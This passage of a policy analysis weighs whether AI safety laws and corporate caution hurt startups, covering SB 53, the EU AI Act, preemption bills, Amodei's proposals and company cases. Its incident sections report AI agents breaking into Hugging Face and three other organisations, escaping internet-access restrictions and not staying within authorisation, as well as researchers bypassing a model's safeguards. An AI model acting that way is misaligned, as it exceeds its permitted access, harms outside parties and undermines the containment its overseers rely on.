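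Startups that rent models could also pay for compliance through higher prices. Suppose a developer with $500 million in revenue spends $10 million a year on compliance and passes all of it on to customers. Its prices rise by 2 per cent, so a startup that pays $200,000 a year for access pays another $4,000, which is unlikely to put it out of business. But a developer who gives a model away can't pass the cost on and has to bear it or stop, so the argument that a light law spares startups is still weakest for open-weight models.

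### The laws that passed

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts, including Li, for advice on regulating frontier AI, and their June 2025 report shaped SB 53. Andreessen Horowitz still objected when Newsom signed the bill. Collin McCune, the firm's head of government affairs, acknowledged that the law had some thoughtful provisions for startups, but thought that regulating how companies develop AI risked squeezing out startups and entrenching the largest firms.

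The text gives that prediction little support for application startups. It gives more for young frontier laboratories, because the exemption is slightly narrower than Amodei's summary suggested. A developer with less than $500 million in revenue that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations doesn't have to write the full safety framework, but it must still publish a short transparency report when it releases the model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. By the same rough arithmetic, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million, so a company with these duties can presumably afford to file the reports.

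The large companies don't seem to have found SB 53 very demanding either. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for the law alongside its own safety policy, and he describes the first as being for the law and the second as being "for real". He is criticizing the law as weak, but his example is also a reason to doubt that the law costs anyone very much.

Jack Clark, whose speech would provoke Sacks four months later, criticized New York's RAISE Act when the legislature passed it in June 2025. He wrote that it was too broad and might expose smaller companies to multimillion-dollar fines for technical violations. Andrew Gounardes, the state senator who sponsored the bill, replied that he had designed it not to apply to small companies. Clark's concern was reasonable for young laboratories, since that version covered developers based on their spending on computing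 and allowed fines of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it in December. The final version exempts developers with revenue below $500 million and caps fines at $3 million. Anthropic's public criticism that the bill could hurt small companies is some evidence that the company was not trying to burden them.

Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and New York laws because all three rely on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Illinois also requires audits of developers with more than $500 million in revenue. An audit costs more than publishing a document because an outside auditor needs staff time and access, but companies below the revenue threshold are exempt.

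California's SB 813 and AB 1405, both of September 2026, concern the people who do such checking. Senator Jerry McNerney's 2025 version of SB 813 proposed that the state approve private bodies to certify AI systems, and that developers with a certificate have a better defence in court. AB 1405, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the same year, proposed making AI auditors register with the state and follow rules on conflicts of interest. Neither proposal requires an application startup to seek a certificate, but its customers might, as the hospitals did in the earlier example, and the fee would then matter a great deal to the startup.

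### Europe's law and the quarrel over its cost

The high-risk part of the EU AI Act is the clearest case of a law that directly affects small companies. It addresses discrimination, product safety and people's rights much more than catastrophic risk, and would probably exist even if nobody worried about that risk. The duties closest to what AI safety advocates asked for apply to the handful of developers who make the most powerful general-purpose models.

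Most of the argument about cost goes back to one study. The European Commission paid the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies to estimate what its 2021 draft of the AI Act would cost. They put the direct cost of compliance at roughly €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth €170,000, plus a few thousand euros for a conformity check. A company without a quality management system might need another €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up.

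Using some of the same figures, the Center for Data Innovation forecast in 2021 that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20 per cent. A business with €10 million in sales might pay up to €400,000 and lose 40 per cent of its profit. The Center is part of ITIF, the think tank that had overstated the fall in investment after the GDPR and is funded partly by technology companies. CEPS replied that its upper estimate of 17 per cent in added costs applied only to high-risk systems, and only to companies that had not yet met any of the requirements.

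The reply undermines the total but does little to help startups, since new companies are the most likely to have no quality management system. Setting one up would cost €193,000 at the low estimate, which is about 2 per cent of annual sales for a company that sells €10 million a year and 19 per cent for one that sells €1 million. The studies differed mainly on how many companies would have to pay this, and both had sponsors with an interest in the answer.

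The final Act includes measures to reduce the burden on small firms. They get free and priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where they can try out a product under supervision, as well as simpler documentation and lower fees for conformity checks. For most violations, a large firm can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its turnover, whichever is higher, while for a small firm the limit is whichever is lower. A startup with €2 million in sales therefore risks a fine of €60,000 instead of €15 million. The lower limit does little for a startup that is trying to follow the rules but can't afford the staff to do so.

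In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies asked the Commission to "stop the clock" on the Act for two years. The signatories included Mistral, a young French developer of frontier models, as well as Airbus and the chip-equipment maker ASML. Large established firms were thus asking for relief from a rule that should have helped them, according to the theory of raising rivals' costs. The Commission refused at first, then proposed a delay that November. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the change took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. They had been due in August 2026 and August 2027.

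The forecasts for high-risk systems therefore remain untested. The delay gives startups 12 to 16 more months of sales before they have to pay for compliance, but it also prolongs their uncertainty about which documents customers will ask for.

### Is the patchwork the real burden?

Many opponents of state AI laws worry more about the number of laws than about any single one. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, argued at a Washington panel on 1 December 2026 that inconsistent state rules fall especially hard on small businesses and could make some of them withdraw from a state. He gave the example of laws that make online services verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do so, according to Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

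The trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), about $561 billion of this, or 94 per cent, is extra tax revenue that CCIA's economist expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends mostly on the group's own forecast of adoption, and no part of it measures what startups pay to comply.

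Conflicting rules are a real problem for a small company that sells in 50 states, because it needs a lawyer to work out which laws apply, even though most don't. But this is a poor argument against the catastrophic-risk laws in particular. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois impose essentially no duties on an application startup, so having three of them costs it no more than having one. The rules that do apply to such a startup cover hiring, children, privacy and chatbots.

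Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was of that second kind and regulated AI in decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Colorado rewrote it before a court had ruled on lawsuits from the Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the law that Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2026 as a notice-based replacement. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements.

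A Utah bill suggests that opponents of state AI rules don't always distinguish between rules that cover small companies and rules that don't. HB 286, proposed by the Republican legislator Doug Fiefia, covered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and put the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. In February 2026 the White House called it "an unfixable bill", and it died in the state Senate, although a House committee had approved it without dissent (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill left out small companies, so protecting them can't have been the main reason for opposing it.

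Industry groups propose preemption as a remedy, meaning that federal law would override state law. Congress has tried several versions. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that by November Republicans were looking for another way to pass a ban. In December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to sue states and threatened some of their federal broadband money. The Federal Trade Commission proposed its own policy in July 2026. An executive order isn't a statute, and EPIC maintains that neither the president nor the commission has the power to cancel a state's law.

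Newer proposals offer some federal safety rules in exchange for preempting state laws. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would codify existing federal programmes and suspend state laws for three years, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about "dangers of advanced AI". More than 200 state legislators wrote to oppose the suspension. OpenAI's own framework drew a similar complaint. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that it set out preemption in far more detail than the tests, thresholds and assessors on which the rest of the plan depended.

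Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It covers only developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, and would stop states from adding new duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published a summary that changed this to "floor preemption", which would let stricter state laws stand. The change would make no difference to most startups, since the bill never applied to them, but large developers would face several sets of rules instead of one.

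As of early December 2026, no federal statute overrides the states' AI laws, and a new one would be hard to pass. Democrats will control both houses from January, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate (Wiblin, *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). Even if all the Democrats voted together, they would need 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

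Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced bills that would pause work on systems trained with more than 10²⁵ operations until a federal review process exists, and permanently ban superintelligence. Penalties reach 20 years in prison, according to *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026). Both bills are in committee. If one passed, the criticism that safety advocacy harms startups would be much stronger than it is against SB 53. Training with 10²⁵ operations costs roughly $14 million in computing, which a well-funded startup can afford, and every startup counting on a better model would have to wait for one.

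### Amodei's proposals

Amodei's plans have become stricter over 2026. In January, an analysis in Lawfare found that he had repeatedly stressed that rules should spare smaller companies not working at the frontier. In June, his company published its Advanced AI Framework alongside his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In September, his *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed three steps. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, frontier companies in democracies would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian countries.

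The June framework (Anthropic, 2026) is clearest on small firms. It would cover a developer only if it trains models using more than 10²⁵ operations and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The revenue threshold would rise with inflation. A startup with $20 million in revenue that trained such a model would be exempt. The spending test would cover well-funded newcomers that a revenue test alone would miss, such as a laboratory with no revenue and a $1.5 billion research budget.

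A covered company would test its models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research that speeds up the other three. It would publish a risk report at least every six months, report serious incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reports that fines would grow with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations, so a company just over the coverage threshold would face smaller fines than OpenAI.

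These two conditions are the best reply to Sacks's prediction, in a post reproduced by 24/7 Wall St., that the bill that circulated in October would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". If the draft kept the financial condition from June, a startup that fine-tunes a 10²⁵ model would have no duties until it became a very large business. If the draft dropped it, Sacks is right to object, because the computing threshold alone would cover companies that nobody would call frontier developers, and more of them each year as chips improve. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* supports one part of Anthropic's draft, which defines catastrophic risk as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

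The second part of Amodei's essay, published on 30 November, outlines a law with five elements: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself (the waiting period of 60 to 90 days), and pacing the frontier. In September, he had considered two methods for pacing the frontier: a cap on computing for capabilities research, and a rule that blocks models above a certain capability until their safeguards catch up. He now prefers the second, as Michael Parekh explains in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). Parekh says the tests and blocking powers together are close to a licence to train.

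All five elements are aimed at frontier companies, and most startups would have nothing to file. But a threshold based on capability wouldn't naturally exempt small companies. The June framework already anticipates such a threshold, because the computing needed to train a dangerous model may fall. If a company of 15 people could train one for $5 million, lawmakers would have to either burden a startup or leave a dangerous model uncovered. Amodei's proposals don't remove this conflict, which Newsom also pointed to when he vetoed SB 1047.

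How officials used the power to block a model would also affect startups. Le Pogam, the Argil founder, objected in remarks carried by Freedom Bunker that Amodei spends pages on making AI behave and none on making the regulator behave. The Cato Institute worries that a president could shut down models whose owners or output he dislikes, and wants the government to have to defend any shutdown before a judge. The June framework does include options for this, such as making the agency sue instead of acting alone. For a startup whose product runs on one company's model, these procedures may matter more than its own exemption.

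Delay would affect startups in the same indirect way. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed training its next flagship model until January and is holding back general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse. A startup that had planned a product around the next model has to wait, but so do its rivals, unless another developer supplies a better model. Supporters of a ban think all of this is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Casar's response that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control".

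Amodei wants any federal law mainly to set minimum standards, leaving states free to go further in most areas, so his plan wouldn't give startups the single national rulebook that CCIA is asking for. He also wants companies to remain liable under existing law for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with an AI statute. A startup too small for any of his five rules could still be sued if its product hurt someone, as it can today.

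## Company cases: what caution cost, and what its absence cost

Companies also make safety decisions that no law requires, such as holding a model back, refusing a customer, or launching a product before it is ready. Outsiders can partly see the effects of some of these decisions, though each case has more than one possible explanation.

### Anthropic's first Claude

In the summer of 2022, Anthropic, then a startup of about 50 people, finished training a chatbot named Claude. Perrigo writes in *Inside Anthropic* that the team was in awe of it and that Amodei knew releasing it could make the company rich and famous. He held it back, and Claude came out in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

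Amodei explained on a podcast in February 2026 that he had worried a release would start an arms race and leave too little time to build AI safely. Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026) quotes him calling the decision "very commercially expensive", and NDTV reports that Anthropic lost its lead in the market as a result.

The loss is hard to measure. ChatGPT gained an estimated 100 million users in two months and became the best-known chatbot. Claude might have had some of that success, but probably not all of it. In its early weeks ChatGPT often ran out of capacity and turned users away, even with Microsoft's data centres behind it, and Anthropic had far less computing power. Anthropic later grew mainly by selling to businesses and programmers, to whom it mattered less which chatbot had been first.

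Anthropic also had the money to wait, because it had raised $580 million that spring. A startup with nine months of cash might not have survived the same decision. The benefit to the world was small, since ChatGPT set off the race a few months later anyway.

### OpenAI's five days without Altman

Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University who sat on OpenAI's board, praised Anthropic's delay in a paper she co-wrote in October 2023. The paper described the delay as a costly signal, meaning an action that is credible because whoever takes it gives something up, and contrasted it with the rush that ChatGPT had set off. Altman complained to her about the paper and, according to Toner, then tried to get her off the board.

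On 17 November the board fired Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and Toner left the board.

There is little evidence that the directors were trying to slow OpenAI down. Emmett Shear, the interim chief executive, wrote that the board had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024, a law firm's review attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development. However, the new board commissioned that review and published only a summary.

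Toner has since said that the board learned about ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told the directors he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Ilya Sutskever, another of the directors who fired him, testified in 2025 that he had written a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. By these accounts, safety was one of several subjects on which the directors felt they couldn't trust what Altman told them.

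The crisis could have destroyed the company, but its lasting financial cost seems to have been close to zero. It put at risk a sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, but the sale went ahead a few months later at roughly that value. *The Information* reported that more than 100 OpenAI customers contacted Anthropic that weekend, and a startup whose product ran on OpenAI's models had good reason to want a second supplier.

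The people most worried about safety lost more. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on how to control future AI systems, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability, such as giving serious help to someone making a biological weapon. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. This commitment didn't depend on what rivals did. On 24 February 2026, the company replaced the commitment with a weaker one.

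Anthropic (2026) explained in its announcement that its tests were less conclusive than it had hoped. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low. But it couldn't prove that the risk was high either, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Washington had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. The strictest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to build alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report that described the highest standard of security against theft as "currently not possible".

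Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) puts most weight on competition, which it says creates a "collective action problem". If a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. The lone careful team in the race model has the same problem. PC Gamer reported that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

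Under the new policy, Anthropic's promises depend on its position relative to competitors. If it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every close competitor can make such a case, Anthropic will do the same, delaying if necessary. If one competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at no greater cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, but won't necessarily delay. Anthropic does not promise to delay when it is level with a careless rival, the situation that most worries people who fear a race. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

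Critics of AI safety advocacy can fairly cite this change, because the company best known for caution decided it could not promise to be cautious alone. But Anthropic had not yet lost its place because of a pause. According to the policy, the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", and according to the announcement, the safeguards it introduced in May 2025 came "at reasonable costs". GovAI counts 11 other companies that have adopted similar frameworks, which suggests that they too expected the burden to be manageable. So Anthropic gave up the pledge because it expected caution to set it back later, when AI was more capable.

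Anthropic may also have had commercial motives, since investors don't like a promise that could stop a company's main product. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* examines how far Anthropic broke its word. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change inside the company, thinks the specific commitments were a mistake from the start. He hadn't yet joined Anthropic when it made them.

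### The dispute with the Department of War

In the same month, Anthropic refused to give up two other limits. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 and wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. Talks failed, and on 4 March 2026 Anthropic received a letter naming it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic objected that the government had historically reserved this label for adversaries of the United States and had never before publicly applied it to an American company.

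The two decisions are compatible, because a company that refuses a use can lose a customer, while one that pauses might lose its position at the frontier. The $200 million is about 4 per cent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion, a figure that Mowshowitz takes from the *Wall Street Journal* in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Amodei wrote that the designation affected customers only when they used Claude as a direct part of contracts with the department, so the vast majority were unaffected. A startup with one large government customer would have lost a larger share of its revenue by refusing.

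Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk also created problems for other companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that government contractors who rely on Claude face legal risk and disruption. A small defence supplier might find it easier to drop Claude than to prove that it uses the model only on civilian work. But Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* notes that contractors don't have to remove Claude unless a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

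Courts have disagreed about why the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that a federal judge in California struck down one of the two designations in August as "unlawful retaliation". The judge found that the government had penalised the company for speaking publicly about how officials should use AI. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, under a law with a broader definition of risk. The majority held that this designation followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term and was unrelated to its advocacy. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges' view that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

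If the California judge is right, talking about AI safety cost Anthropic business. If only the Washington court is right, Anthropic lost business because it restricted a product, and a company that stayed silent but insisted on the same terms would have lost it too. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which the government opposed on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The company listed the Pentagon among the risks in its stock-market filing (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

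### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a Commerce Department directive led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that officials acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way to bypass some of the model's safeguards. The government lifted the order on 30 June, and customers regained access to the model the next day.

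This caution was the government's rather than Anthropic's. The company maintains that it was excessive because, in its own tests, several weaker models already on sale could do what the researchers had got Fable 5 to do. Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* quotes Anthropic's objection that the same standard, applied to every company, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic is not a neutral judge of this, though it says government testers agreed that its safeguards were extremely strong.

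Anthropic lost almost three weeks of sales of its best model just after launching it. To bring the model back, it added a filter that blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic had already made other sacrifices voluntarily. In the month before the launch, it had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards by moving staff from other teams, and it had deliberately set the filters to refuse many requests that were probably innocent.

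The interruption probably hurt startups less than it sounds, because few could have built a product around a model that had been on sale for three days, and Anthropic's older models still worked. Italian companies lost ChatGPT entirely. The law firm Steptoe took the episode as a warning not to let anything critical depend on a single model. That is sensible advice, but maintaining a second supplier takes a small company time and money.

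Anthropic's revenue growth slowed to 45 per cent in the third quarter, but the suspension does not seem to be the reason, since most of it fell in the second quarter. Mowshowitz blames other things, including users' dislike of several Claude models and strong competition from OpenAI.

### The Hugging Face breach and the pauses that followed

Hugging Face, which is much smaller than OpenAI, hosts open-weight models and data that thousands of other developers use. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, published in August, OpenAI learned only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face therefore dealt with the attack for the first week without knowing where it came from.

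OpenAI decided how carefully to run the test, and Hugging Face suffered the consequences. Like the pedestrians in the earlier car-brakes example, Hugging Face was not a customer and had no say in how much OpenAI spent on containing its agents.

The breach did not ruin Hugging Face. The Next Web reported in September that Nvidia had confirmed it was buying the company for $12.93 billion, almost three times its 2023 valuation. The price doesn't show that the breach was harmless, because nobody knows what Nvidia would have paid without it. A smaller startup might have lost its customers before any buyer appeared.

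Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during tests the company had set up wrongly, the Anadolu Agency reported. A company can argue for caution in public and still be careless, so its reputation alone is poor evidence of how safely it works.

OpenAI responded by pausing the training that prepares its latest models for release for two weeks. According to its September post *Path to Astra*, it also held back its largest planned training run of this type until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Neither company fell far behind, partly because both slowed down at about the same time. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it restarted the large run.

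On 20 September, an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got past restrictions on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run, then paused all other training, testing and use involving tools for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. A few days later, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorisation in internal tests.

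By the third week of November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. Mowshowitz noted that it matched Anthropic's newest model, Claude Fable 5.2, on one general index of ability and was three points behind on another. So shelving a flagship model seems to have delayed OpenAI by a month or two, but the company stayed in the leading group. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic had the best model on the market for much of that time, and he expected its sales to benefit. But Anthropic had released that model, Claude Opus 5.5, on 22 September, before the news about GPT-6.1 Astra came out, and customers might have switched to it anyway.

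It is debatable whether these delays should be blamed on caution. OpenAI paused because its agents had already done damage, and better containment in July might have made the first pause unnecessary. A critic who blames AI safety advocates would have to show that OpenAI could have carried on safely, or that it would have carried on if nobody had been warning about such things. The pauses may also have prevented attacks, which would leave no record.

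Mowshowitz took Anthropic's October filing to mean that the company would not slow down on its own. A month later, Anthropic postponed its next flagship model without waiting for anyone else to do the same. Apparently it was willing to accept a delay of weeks, though it still won't promise an open-ended one.

### Cruise and Waymo

Cruise and Waymo offer the best comparison because both ran self-driving taxis in San Francisco under the same regulators. Cruise was a Y Combinator startup that General Motors bought in 2016. Waymo belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. In August 2023 California allowed both to charge for driverless rides in the city at any hour.

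On 2 October 2023, a human driver there hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi also hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while it tried to pull over. When Cruise's staff met officials the next day, they played a video of the accident but did not point out the dragging. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits. The main reasons it gave were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety.

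Cruise then stopped its driverless service across the country. Its chief executive resigned, and in December the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off about a quarter of its staff. In 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator, $500,000 to settle a criminal charge over a false report, and $112,500 to a Californian regulator. These payments total about $2.1 million, a small fraction of the more than $10 billion that General Motors had spent on Cruise when it stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

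Waymo kept its permits and was giving more than 150,000 paid rides a week by then. It had accidents too. In early 2024, for instance, it recalled its software after two of its cars hit the same towed pickup truck. Regulators did not shut a company down for every collision, so Cruise's lack of candour probably hurt the company more than the accident alone would have.

Even so, the accident may not have ended Cruise. The company was already losing about $2 billion a year, and General Motors said it was leaving because of the cost of expansion and increasing competition. Waymo had started four years earlier and had a richer owner. Cruise was also unlucky, since a human driver caused the first collision. The comparison supports the claim that carelessness with regulators can be ruinous, but it can't show how long a more careful Cruise would have lasted.

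### Character.AI, ChatGPT and the courts

Two former Google engineers founded Character.AI in 2021. Its app lets people talk with invented characters, and many of its users were teenagers. In October 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, alleging that one of its chatbots had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide. Other families also sued. In November 2025 Character.AI stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. In January 2026 the company and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle several of the cases on undisclosed terms.

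The company's chief executive said that minors made up less than 10 per cent of its users, so it lost a fairly small part of its audience by excluding them. It's unclear how much the lawsuits influenced that decision, since the Federal Trade Commission had begun asking Character.AI and six other companies about the safety of their chatbots that September, and senators had just proposed a ban on companion chatbots for minors.

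In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, the founders returned to Google in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion, which also paid out the company's investors. If founders can sell a startup before its product's harms reach a court, the threat of a lawsuit gives them only a weak reason to be careful.

Other startups now have to comply with a law that grew out of such cases. California's SB 243, which Newsom signed in October 2025, requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and lets people harmed by a violation sue. Unlike SB 53, it has no revenue threshold, so it applies even to a ten-person company. Its supporters talked mostly about children and mental health, and little about catastrophic risk. For a startup that makes companion chatbots, a competitor's carelessness is therefore a bigger threat than SB 53.

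OpenAI faces similar claims on a larger scale. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October 2026, each in their own state's courts. They allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while designing it in ways that put children and other vulnerable people at risk. *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the states want penalties, damages and the profits they say OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. They also want to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models are aligned with human values.

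The complaints against OpenAI allege harm to children and also raise concerns shared by AI safety advocates. Arab News' *Eight US states sue AI giant OpenAI* says the complaints accuse the company of creating rogue models that hacked into other businesses. OpenAI replied that it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them. It had introduced a version for teenagers in August, but the watchdog Common Sense Media found that some of that version's protections did not work as intended.

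No court has ruled on the allegations, so it is too early to say what they will cost. The states borrowed their approach from New Mexico's case against Meta, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Meta agreed in August to an $18 billion settlement over harm to young people on its social networks, so the sums could be large. The attorneys general sued three weeks before an election in which, according to Hashim and Irwin, voters overwhelmingly wanted AI regulation, so politics as well as the evidence may have influenced the timing.

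The states are relying on ordinary consumer protection law, which applies to small companies too. A startup that makes false claims about its chatbot's safety could face the same kind of suit, with far less money for lawyers. A startup that has done nothing wrong could also suffer from an incident at another company. Anthropic warns in its stock-market filing, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, that a serious incident at any frontier developer "could trigger broad reputational damage to the AI industry" and sweeping regulation.

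### How far cases can settle the question

A single case can prove that something happens. Anthropic did give up the chance to be first in 2022, and Hugging Face did suffer from another company's mistake. But a few cases can't show how often caution hurts a company more than it helps. These cases also aren't a random sample, since they are well known because something dramatic happened.

Suppose that 1,000 startups skip a safety test and ten of them cause a scandal that ruins them. If newspapers write only about those ten, readers will think that skipping the test usually ruins a company, although 99 per cent of the companies avoided such a scandal. A startup that spends its last six months testing a product and then runs out of money is even less likely to be noticed, because there are no victims and no court case. People who judge from well-known cases will therefore overestimate how much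 carelessness harms startups and underestimate how much caution does.

Most of the companies here were also unusually rich. Anthropic could turn down the Pentagon, and OpenAI could shelve a finished model, because both had other products and billions of dollars in the bank. To find out how the same choices affect an ordinary startup, researchers would need to pick several hundred young companies before their outcomes were known, record each one's precautions, and count how many were still in business a few years later.

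## Investment, sales, insurance and founder surveys

Nobody has followed a sample of startups in that way, but data companies count venture deals across the whole economy, including many for startups that never make the news. If warnings about AI were causing large numbers of startups to fail, investors should be funding fewer of them or moving their money to other industries.

### Money and deals since 2022

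The yearly totals come from CB Insights' *State of Venture* (2026). Kommersant's *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026) reports CB Insights' count for the first nine months of 2026. The AI totals are also CB Insights figures, as reported in Free Writings' *AI investment reaches all time highs* (2025), AI Info Trend's *What the 2025 State of AI Report Reveals* and Kommersant. The last column is a Stanford University count that MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026) reproduces. A dash means there is no comparable figure.

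| Period | Venture funding, all industries | Deals, all industries | AI funding | Newly funded AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $518.0 billion | 53,930 | – | 1,601 |
| 2023 | $322.3 billion | 42,019 | – | 1,891 |
| 2024 | $342.8 billion | 37,643 | $104.7 billion | 2,049 |
| 2025 | $470.2 billion | 33,532 | $225.8 billion | – |
| January–September 2026 | $698.3 billion | about 23,500 | $495.5 billion | – |

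The number of newly funded AI companies rose 18 per cent in 2023, the year of the Statement on AI Risk, and another 8 per cent in 2024, when California was debating SB 1047. According to AI Info Trend, AI funding then almost doubled in 2025, the year SB 53 became law. The table shows slightly more than a doubling because its 2024 figure comes from an earlier count.

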